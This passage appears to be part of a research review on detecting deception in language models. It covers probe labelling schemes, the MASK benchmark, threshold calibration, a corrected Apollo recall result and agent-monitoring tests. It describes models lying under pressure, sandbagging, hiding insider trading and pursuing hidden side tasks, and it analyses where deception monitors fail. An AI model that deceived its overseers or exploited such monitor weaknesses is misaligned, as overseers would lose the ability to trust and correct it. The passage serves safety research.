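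The labels have little to do with the model's own statements. "No" is the positive example because a harmful system would give that answer if it were candid. Factual questions, where one of the two replies was false, worked nearly as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In these models, triggered and untriggered coding questions differed so much in the middle layers that many directions could separate them. Anthropic suggested that the way it inserted the hidden behaviour may have caused this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar.

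### The instruction pair

The label that later work adopted most widely comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Several groups have since rebuilt their 2025 probe, and their descriptions agree on the main steps:

1. **Choose a fact.** The statements come from the collection by Azaria and Mitchell. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used its 306 true facts.
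2. **Write two instructions.** One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. This contrast follows Zou and colleagues.
3. **Insert the fact as the model's reply.** The experimenters place the same words after both instructions. The model doesn't write them.
4. **Cut off the end.** "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" can still continue truthfully or falsely.
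5. **Fit the classifier.** Logistic regression learns, from the activations at one layer, which instruction came before the reply.

The probe reads only the tokens of the reply, because the instruction states the label in plain words. In Bajwa and Poesio's Pluto example, that leaves 7 of 56 tokens. The model processes the instruction before the reply, so the activations on the reply tokens can still carry information about the instruction. The probe can learn only from that information, since the text of the reply is identical in both versions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whom Bajwa and Poesio quote, wrote that the difference in activations "should represent the model's 'intent' to complete the fact deceptively".

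The rebuilt versions differ in which tokens they use and how they use them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained on only a few tokens near the cut, whereas Natarajan and colleagues averaged over the whole remaining reply. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, treated every remaining token as a separate training example.

| Rebuilt by | Removed from the end | Activations used in training |
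|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | 5 tokens | Average over all remaining tokens |
| Cooney and colleagues | 5 words | Last 5 of the remaining tokens |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 5 tokens | Each remaining token separately |
| Bajwa and Poesio | 5 words | Last token, average or a learned weighting |

The choice of tokens may not matter much. It explained less than 1% of the variation in probe scores when Natarajan and colleagues compared five selection methods, although these did not include the one Cooney and colleagues used. The accounts also differ on the facts. Natarajan and colleagues describe them as a mixture of true and false statements, while Bajwa and Poesio used only true ones.

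### Four combinations of statement and instruction

The true statement "The longest river in Africa is the Nile" and a false version that names the Congo instead can each follow an instruction to be honest or one to deceive. The table shows the label that each of the four combinations would receive in training, where "positive" means the class the detector should flag.

| Instruction | Statement | Truth probe | Instruction-pair probe | Probe trained on an obedient model's own replies |
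|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Nile (true) | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Honest | Congo (false) | Positive | Negative | Does not occur |
| Deceptive | Nile (true) | Negative | Positive | Does not occur |
| Deceptive | Congo (false) | Positive | Positive | Positive |

If the model knows the answer and the words are its own, only the two rows with the Congo are lies. A truth probe is trained to flag both. An instruction-pair probe is trained to flag a truthful reply from a model told to deceive and to ignore a lie that nobody asked for. Removing the last five words reduces both statements to "The longest river", which is neither true nor false, so the probe can learn only from the instruction.

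The last column explains why the two labels are easy to confuse. A model that always obeys is honest when told to be honest and lies when told to lie, so "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" describe the same examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the rate at which the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

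where d is the share of replies that are lies under each instruction. If a model lies in 5% of replies under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, the labels agree in ½(0.95 + 0.85) = 90% of cases. A detector of instructions would then look like a good detector of lies. Only the cases in the two middle rows can tell them apart.

### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much each part of this recipe affects a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

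These shares partly reflect how widely each factor was varied. The facts were all short statements and the only layers tested were 20, 25 and 31, whereas the paper's 57 instruction pairs ranged from general appeals to honesty to instructions about forgery, hoaxes and jokes. Still, a much larger model gave the same result, so the instruction's dominance is unlikely to be specific to Gemma.

They then fixed the other choices and compared instruction pairs on ten test sets of replies written by the models themselves. Sixteen of the pairs each targeted one type of deception from a published classification, such as evasion, concealment or the white lie. The default pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using 50 examples from each of three test sets, averaged 0.721. When they picked the best targeted probe for each test set after seeing the results, the average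 rose to 0.797.

| Test set | Default pair | Best targeted pair, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The MASK benchmark first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. On MASK's questions about known facts, the default probe did worse than chance because it tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies. The probe did little better than chance on sandbagging, although Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on Llama 3.3 70B, had scored above 0.96 in tests of that kind.

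The activations contained something that separated the two classes. Probes trained on part of a test set and scored on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. But a probe trained this way can use any peculiarity of its test set, so its score is an upper limit, not a realistic target for a detector used on new material.

### Intent, instruction or role-play

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. They argue that changing the facts from whales to historical dates hardly affects the probe, while changing the kind of dishonesty in the instruction affects it greatly. This shows that the probe isn't tied to a subject, but it doesn't separate intent from instruction. The instruction determines the label, so changing it redefines the positive class, which changing the facts doesn't do. Jayabahu points out that the 70.6% describes differences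 between fitted probes, all scored on the same data, so it can't be used to infer what changes inside a model when it deceives.

Natarajan and colleagues' examples fit their conclusion badly. The default probe flagged many harmless replies that contained fiction. In another example, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who could omit or downplay information, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer, but a probe built from instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

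That would also account for the score of 0.374. A probe that registered only pressure to lie should score near 0.5 on the MASK questions, since both honest and dishonest replies follow prompts that press for a lie. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest replies under pressure as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The training pairs may explain why. If the facts are true, every positive example is the beginning of a true statement from a model that has been told to deceive, so the model appears to be disobeying its instruction, and the probe may partly have learned to detect disobedience.

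Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this confusion. They asked a model for a sum such as 7 + 6, told it to put the answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". If a probe tracks truth, it should rank the correct answers as more honest. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on Llama 3.3 70B, so it mostly ranked the wrong answers in the right brackets higher. A truth probe trained on plain statements did even worse, at 0.070, although its training data contained no instructions. The training pairs therefore can't fully explain the confusion. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models learn honesty as one of the rules they must follow, so that breaking any rule produces activations similar to those for lying.

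In their main experiment, they had three models role-play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. In the ordinary version, the false answers follow the persona prompt and the true ones follow a standard helpful-assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the stricter version, both true and false answers follow the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

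| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Truth probe with statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pair, Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instruction pair, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Incentive to lie in a role, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
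| One question and two answers, Anthropic | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.862 to below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer, while the chat-format truth probe barely changed. The older instruction-pair method of Zou and colleagues kept most of its accuracy, though. It uses nearly the same data and instructions, but its direction is the main pattern in the differences between paired activations. The label alone therefore doesn't determine how much a probe depends on the prompt.

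The personas are also an awkward test of intent. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if it suits the persona. But a flat-earther who denies that the Earth is round isn't trying to mislead anyone, so a probe that detected intent would have no reason to flag the denial. On that view, the 0.438 is acceptable and the 0.862 is the problem, because the probe flagged role-play when the prompts differed.

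Further evidence comes from Jayabahu, who inserted replies that could not be lies because they said nothing about the question. Probes could still identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that its probes detected whether the model was operating under a deceptive prompt, not whether it had deceived anyone. Kumar regards this as potentially useful, since such a probe could flag a model working under deceptive instructions even when its output is correct.

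The best argument for the intent reading comes from tests without an instruction to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe also scored above 0.96 on the simulated insider trading, where, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes, the model deceives without being told to. The probe therefore can't have been detecting an order to lie. It could still have responded to something broader that insider trading shares with the training prompts, such as playing a part or saying what a situation seems to demand. This broader reading would explain both the successes and the false alarms on fiction and on the Boeing reply, so it currently has more support than intent alone. It remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varies intent while keeping the role and the instruction fixed.

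A deception detector sometimes needs to use the context. In AI Liar, a common test set, each scenario uses the same reply twice, and only the background information in the prompt makes one version deceptive. A detector that ignored the prompt could therefore do no better than chance on this set.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues infer from the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 that a company should decide which kinds of deception it fears and build a probe for each. The higher figure overstates the benefit of this plan, because a probe picked as the best of many on the test data may have scored well partly by luck. To test this, they split each test set in half and chose the best targeted probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% expected by chance. The choice is therefore partly reproducible, though less so on the sets where every probe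 does badly.

They also generated a new test set for each of the sixteen types of deception. The probe for the matching type beat the default in 12 cases and ranked among the top three of the sixteen probes in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery scored around 0.99, but many of the other probes also scored highly on those test sets. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated (0.85 on average). The sixteen types thus seem to correspond to a handful of distinct directions, which weakens the case for many specialised probes but not for a few.

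Kumar also favours several probes over one, but when Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Their tests covered a broad mixture of prompted lies, while the targeted approach is expected to help mainly where the type of deception is known, so the result doesn't refute that approach. It suggests that varying the instructions is not enough to produce a better general probe.

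Von Klinski and colleagues improved a single probe by returning to truth labels. They kept the truth probe's simple statements and added questions with prompts that tell the model to answer wrongly. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. This adds both rows with a deceptive instruction from the table of four combinations, with the truth probe's labels, so obeying the instruction no longer predicts truth. This probe was the best in both persona tests on Llama, and its AUROC in those tests was at least 0.900 on all three models. Its perfect score on the brackets test is less impressive, because they built the training data to remove that confusion.

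A simpler experiment by Jayabahu shows how much such additional examples can matter. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. As with Bob in the "quirky" models, only the conversations with rivals separate the truth from the answer the task calls for. Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the model's last layer, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on those with rivals, while one trained on both kinds reached 1.000. The first probe scored low because its training data fit both the truth and the answer the task calls for, not because the model had lost or hidden the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only have detected a copy.

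Both remedies need examples in which the model is known to answer falsely or has been told to. The resulting probes detect false statements, but may not detect the kinds of deception that led Natarajan and colleagues to recommend several probes, such as concealment and partial truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on short answers, nearly all clearly right or wrong, so it is still unknown whether a single probe could also detect a reply that misleads by omission.

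## Scoring a transcript and setting the alarm threshold

A probe produces 200 scores for a 200-token reply, but a monitor has to make a single decision about whether to flag it. The monitor's designers therefore have to choose how to combine the scores and how high the result must be to trigger an alarm. Early truth probes usually scored one activation from the end of a short statement, so there was nothing to combine, and 0.5 was a natural threshold because true and false statements were about equally common in the test data. Neither method works for long conversations in which deception is rare.

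### Averaging over the reply

The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scores each token of a reply and averages the results. When Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it, they averaged over all the tokens in the model's message except its private reasoning. For a reply of T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, the score is

S = (1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b) = w·h̄ + b,

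where h̄ is the average activation. Scoring every token and then averaging therefore gives the same number as averaging the activations and scoring once, provided the sigmoid is not applied before the averaging.

Averaging reduces the noise in individual scores. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost*, Parrack compared several scoring rules on five datasets and found that averaging over the full reply was among the strongest, with a mean AUROC of 0.94. Rules that relied on a single token did worse. The probes detected deception well in whole responses but poorly in individual statements.

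Averaging the token scores dilutes a short lie in a long reply. Suppose 15 tokens of a 300-token reply state a lie and score 4 each, while the other 285 score 0. The average is 0.2, so an honest reply whose tokens all score 0.3 would look more suspicious. Averaging suits the instruction-pair label, since an instruction to deceive applies to every token that follows it, but it suits a truth label less well because truth is a property of a particular statement.

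### Asking the model whether it lied

Another approach is to add a question after the reply and read the probe at the model's answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already tried this with a probe trained without such questions. Cooney and colleagues trained one specifically for the purpose, the Did-You-Lie probe:

1. **Set up the lie.** A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The user asks which country a famous city is in.
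2. **Check the knowledge.** The researchers keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under neutral wording.
3. **Ask the follow-up.** The user asks "Did you lie in the last message?" and requires a yes or a no. The researchers discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses.
4. **Fit the classifier.** It learns from the activations at the yes-or-no token, taken from one layer, whether the model had lied.

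Unlike the instruction-pair probe, this probe learns from replies that the model wrote itself. The instruction to deny the lie puts "no" in both classes, so a probe that relied only on the word would miss every lie that the model denied. However, "yes" still identifies a lie, because after the filtering it only follows lies.

The wording of the question made a small difference overall. On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 both for asking whether the model had been honest and for asking whether its answer was truthful. The effect was larger for some models. Asking about honesty instead of lying lowered balanced accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to 0.73, while asking about truthfulness raised it for Gemma 2 9B from 0.70 to 0.79.

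The rebuilt instruction-pair probe had a median of 0.84 on the same kind of test, so the follow-up question did not generally improve detection of prompted lies, though it helped with models trained to lie. Anthropic had used a similar idea in 2024, when it built a sleeper-agent probe from the answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

### Comparing "Yes" with "No"

Hollinsworth and colleagues also use follow-up questions, but they supply the answer themselves. Their training set, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts. In about three quarters of them, a follow-up question comes after material from an existing dataset. For example, they take a truthful or deceptive answer from MASK, add the question "Did you answer accurately?", and insert "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply.

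The label depends on whether this last reply is false, whereas the Did-You-Lie probe learns whether the earlier answer was a lie. The two labels differ when the model confesses:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Did-You-Lie label | FIBS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Claims to have been honest | Negative | Negative |
| Honest | Claims to have lied | Discarded | Positive |
| Lie | Claims to have been honest | Positive | Positive |
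| Lie | Admits the lie | Positive | Negative |

In FIBS, neither the first answer nor the reply to the follow-up determines the label alone, so a probe has to relate the two. This also makes it possible to score a transcript twice, once with each answer in place. In monitoring agents, one of the questions is "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", to which a misbehaving agent would lie by answering "No". The contrast score is then

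contrast = (probe output after "No") − (probe output after "Yes").

The following invented outputs illustrate why the subtraction helps.

| What the agent did | After "No" | After "Yes" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the user asked | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Also copied a private file | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.35 |

On its own, the output after "No" would rank the innocent agent as more suspicious, perhaps because something else in its transcript raises both outputs. Subtracting one output from the other removes much of that shared effect and ranks the two agents correctly.

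Hollinsworth and colleagues use contrast pairs, as Burns and colleagues did, but they ask about the model's own conduct rather than facts in the world, and they train with labels, which Burns and colleagues did not use.

Such a question also provides a simple baseline that needs no probe, since one can compare the probabilities the model gives to the admission and the denial. The choice of question matters most for small models. On one set of agent tasks, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

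### Probes that read several layers and tokens

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe larger than the standard linear one. All four use six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

The first, LinearEnsemble, fits a separate logistic regression at each layer and averages the outputs. MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks of 256 hidden units each. Both use only the last token of the final reply. The other two use all the tokens of the final user message and the reply.

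EFC, short for early-fusion covariance, joins the six activations at each token into one long vector and compresses it to 64 numbers. It then computes each number's average across tokens and how the numbers vary together. The variation matters because a probe that only averages can't distinguish between replies with the same average. For example, a compressed number that is 3 on one token and −3 on another has the same average as one that is 0 on both, but its variance is 9 instead of 0.

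The fourth probe, called axial, is a small transformer, the type of network on which language models are built. Each of its four blocks combines information across tokens and then across layers. The table gives the sizes for Qwen3.5-397B and results on held-out examples from FIBS.

| Probe | Tokens read | Trainable parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last one | 24,582 | 0.925 |
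| MLPEnsemble | Last one | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | Whole final exchange | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Whole final exchange | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The advantage of the larger probes is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The first two AUROCs are averages over six single-layer probes, not scores for the combined probes, and the held-out examples come from the same sources as the training data. On agent transcripts from outside FIBS, the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where axial and EFC reached 0.98 and LinearEnsemble reached 0.89.

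All four leave the language model unchanged and minimise the same logistic loss as a truth probe. But a probe with seven million parameters is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the probe itself might compute the answer from other information in the activations. This matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents the truth in a simple form than to someone who only needs reliable alarms.

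### Why monitoring needs a threshold

Mallen and colleagues scored their ELK probes by the share of an AUROC gap they recovered, which requires no threshold. This was reasonable for their purpose, because a probe that has to answer a yes-or-no question can favour whichever answer looks more likely to be true. A monitor usually has no second answer to compare with a reply, so it needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Because the people who investigate alarms have limited time, the useful measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%.

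Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly in how much they catch at a fixed false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared EFC with Claude Haiku 5.5, which monitored the agent by reading its text. EFC had an AUROC of 0.980 and Haiku had 0.976, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, EFC caught 73% of the steps taken after the agent had begun its hidden task, while Haiku caught 35%. Another text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an AUROC of 0.937 but no usable threshold at 1%. More than 1% of innocent steps received its maximum suspicion score of 100, which was also the score for requests that the provider blocked, so even the strictest threshold would have flagged too many.

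Even a good result at 1% can mean that nearly all alarms are false. Suppose that a model writes 100,000 replies, of which 10 are deceptive, and that a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 deceptive replies. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 honest ones, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.94%,

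or about one in 106. Perfect recall would raise this only to 0.99%. A lower false-positive rate helps far more, as the table shows for a recall held at 95%. In practice, recall would fall as the threshold rose.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can still be a useful first filter, reducing 100,000 replies to about 1,000 for a slower and more expensive check. But a single alarm would be a poor reason to shut a model down, especially when the monitor scores every step of an agent's work. If false alarms were independent, about 39% of 50-step tasks with no deception would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). False alarms probably cluster within tasks, which would make the true figure lower.

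Cooney and colleagues' main measure, balanced accuracy, doesn't show this problem because it gives honest and deceptive replies equal weight however rare deception is. It still depends on the threshold. If the false-positive rate on the test were exactly 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 would mean a recall of 69%, because (0.69 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.84.

### Where the 1% comes from

Cooney and colleagues set the threshold by running the probe on replies from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and responses, and choosing the score that 1% of the replies exceed. For the Did-You-Lie probe, they add the follow-up question to these replies too. They note that *How to Catch an AI Liar* had not identified an effective way to calibrate its detector, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked unrelated questions.

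A threshold set on ordinary chat may not give the same false-positive rate on other honest text. The default probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged many harmless replies that contained fiction, so a company whose users mostly write stories could see far more than 1% of harmless replies flagged. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in writing, makes the same point about its own thresholds and therefore reports the false-positive rate observed in each test.

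A fixed threshold can also fail when the ranking is partly right. In one test, Qwen 3.5 27B was instructed to hide that it knew the user's gender. The rebuilt instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.68, somewhat better than guessing, but its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main agent comparisons by setting each detector's threshold on the innocent steps of the test itself. This gives every detector the same false-positive rate, so the comparison is fair. But someone deploying a monitor would not have the labels to do this, so recall may be lower in actual use.

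Lower false-positive rates also require much more calibration data. *IdeaLens* sets a threshold only where the expected number of false positives in the calibration set is at least 25. Under that rule, a 1% rate would require 2,500 honest replies, and a 0.01% rate, at which about half of the alarms in the earlier example were real, would require 250,000.

### The corrected Apollo result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method and could match that performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the original paper. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each calibration reply and setting the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from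 all the replies, set the threshold at their 99th percentile, and then compared the average scores of whole replies with that token-level threshold.

With the corrected threshold, recall on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe and its scores did not change, so the drop came entirely from the new threshold.

It may seem odd that the pooled threshold was too low, since individual tokens usually vary more than averages and so should have a higher 99th percentile. Short replies can reverse this. Consider 100 invented honest replies:

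| Number of replies | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 200 | 190 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 5 | All 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | All 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 | All 0.9 | 0.9 |

The three short replies make up 3% of the replies but only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, less than 0.1%. The top 1% of the pool contains 194 tokens, but only 15 score above 0.5, so the pooled threshold is 0.5. All three short replies exceed it, so the real false-positive rate is 3%. To flag only one reply in 100, the threshold must be just above 0.8.

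Suppose there are ten deceptive replies, with averages of 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and seven values above 0.8. The pooled threshold catches nine and the correct one catches seven. The pooled threshold achieves its higher recall only by raising three times as many false alarms as intended. At a rate of 3%, the 100,000 replies in the earlier example would produce about 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

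The error can also go the other way. Without the three short replies, every average would be 0.12, and the pooled threshold of 0.5 would be too high. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the pooled threshold was too low for the Apollo probe. The cause may have been short replies with high scores, or a few extremely high token scores in otherwise ordinary replies.

The correction doesn't change the probe's AUROC, so the evidence that it ranks deceptive replies above honest ones still holds. But the correction weakens the claim that the probe was nearly ready to use as an alarm. Parrack reports that Apollo's probe caught a similarly high 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate across five datasets. If that threshold came from the same code, the figure would need the same check. The 73.2% applies only to the role-playing set, so it can't serve as a corrected recall for the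 other datasets.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter recall considerably. As of October 2026, they appear not to have replied publicly to the correction. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of Goldowsky-Dill's co-authors, for discussions and feedback, but this doesn't show that he agrees with the finding.

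## From question sets to agent transcripts

An AUROC or recall figure measures a probe's performance on one collection of text, and these collections changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026. Early tests used single sentences such as "Lima is in Peru", while some recent ones use agent transcripts, which are records of a model's messages, tool calls and tool results during a task. Researchers also changed what they counted as a positive example and who wrote the text. The table compares the main kinds of test on these points and on whether someone reading the transcript could notice the deception without a probe.

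| Test material | Positive example | Who wrote the text | Could a reader tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | A false statement | The experimenters | Yes, by knowing the fact |
| Replies under pressure (MASK) | A reply that contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions | The tested model | Often, by knowing the fact |
| Insider-trading scenario | A report that hides the reason for a trade | The tested model | Yes, the record contains the reason |
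| Prompted underperformance | A deliberately bad answer | The tested model | Yes, from the prompt or the written reasoning |
| Social-deduction game | A step taken by an impostor | Models playing the game | Yes with the player's role in view, less easily without it |
| Sandbagging audit | Work by a model trained to underperform | The tested model | Hardly, and the auditors mostly failed |
| Agents with a hidden side task | Any step after the side task begins | The tested agent | Mostly, from its actions |
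| Agents under pressure to misreport | A report that misleads, given the record | Other models, including Gemini | Yes, by checking the tool results |

### Replies under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests models on text they write themselves. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed it to measure how often models lie, as distinct from how often they are wrong. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each consists of a proposition, the correct answer, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same proposition. The procedure has three steps:

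1. **Apply pressure.** The model responds to the pressure prompt, for example by writing a press statement.
2. **Establish the belief.** The researchers ask about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. **Compare.** Another language model extracts the value that each reply gives to the proposition, and a program compares the values.

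Ren and colleagues count a reply as a lie if its value differs from the model's belief, regardless of the truth. One proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that believes the rate was 9% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest. If it believes the rate was 11.4% and writes 4%, it has lied. Evasive replies and cases in which the model has no consistent belief are counted separately. Ren and colleagues did not check each reply for an intent to mislead, because they had written the prompts so that a false reply could plausibly deceive someone. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

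Later researchers used the individual replies to test probes, which demands more of the labels than an overall rate of lying does. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. In an overall rate, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but when testing a detector they all do harm. Suppose that a random share e of the labels in each class is wrong. A perfect detector then ranks a pair correctly if both labels are right, incorrectly if both are wrong, and no better than chance if one is wrong. Its expected AUROC is

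(1 − e)² + ½ · 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e.

If 13.6% of labels were wrong at random, a detector could score at most 0.864. But the probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten sets, and at least three of the ten came from MASK. Label errors in those sets must therefore be rarer than 13.6% or follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

### Insider trading and prompted underperformance

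Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios closer to strategic deception, including sandbagging and simulated insider trading, where the model hides from its manager why it made a trade. The probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B across their test sets.

The deception in these tests was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. The trader's record contains the inside information, the trade and the false explanation, so a careful reader can see the lie without looking at activations. A bad answer by itself could be an honest mistake, but the prompt or the reasoning shows that the model gave it deliberately. The high AUROCs therefore show that the activations contain a usable signal, but not that the signal provides information missing from the text.

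Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, formalises this objection while analysing a tool that turns activations into English explanations. A monitor can settle only some claims from its input, so one that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on claims that the transcript leaves open. The transcript already settles whether the trader's explanation is false. It often leaves open what a model plans or intends, and Denamganaï notes that most interest in monitoring concerns claims of that kind.

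The argument holds for an ideal reader who notices everything that can be inferred from the transcript. Real text monitors miss things, particularly in long transcripts, and a probe may be faster or cheaper to run, so a probe can be the better monitor even when all the evidence is in the text. But success in those cases doesn't show how well it would work when the text contains no evidence, the case that motivated much of the interest in reading activations.

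Other tests have the same limitation. EleutherAI reviewed a lie detection contest and observed that the lies were often factual claims a judge could check without understanding goals or intent. It expects such evaluations to become less effective as models grow more capable.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also question whether the positive examples are strategic deception. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives through its appearance alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs, and only this last kind of deception is strategic. They place a model trained to give wrong answers to a user named Alice at the same level as the dog.

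To distinguish deliberate deception from habit, a researcher has to change the circumstances. A dog that keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it has probably learned a habit. Similarly, a researcher could tell the model acting as the simulated trader that its manager already knows about the inside information. If the model still invents another reason for the trade, it probably isn't responding to the manager's beliefs.

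Smith and colleagues also question whether a model that plays a deceptive character in a fictional scenario intends to deceive anyone. They raise this doubt about the scenarios used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and about an example from MASK, although Ren and colleagues had excluded obvious role-play and placeholder names such as "ABC Company". If the doubt is justified, a high AUROC may reflect how well a probe detects acting, and a low one may not mean that the probe detects deception poorly.

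### The Among Us sandbox

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) looked for deception that a model devised itself. In their conference slides, they criticise most other tests for using text that the model didn't write or for forcing a situation or persona on it. In their own test, models played a text version of Among Us, a social-deduction game in which five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors pretend to do the same and secretly eliminate the crewmates. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. The models received the rules but no examples of deception or suggestions to deceive.

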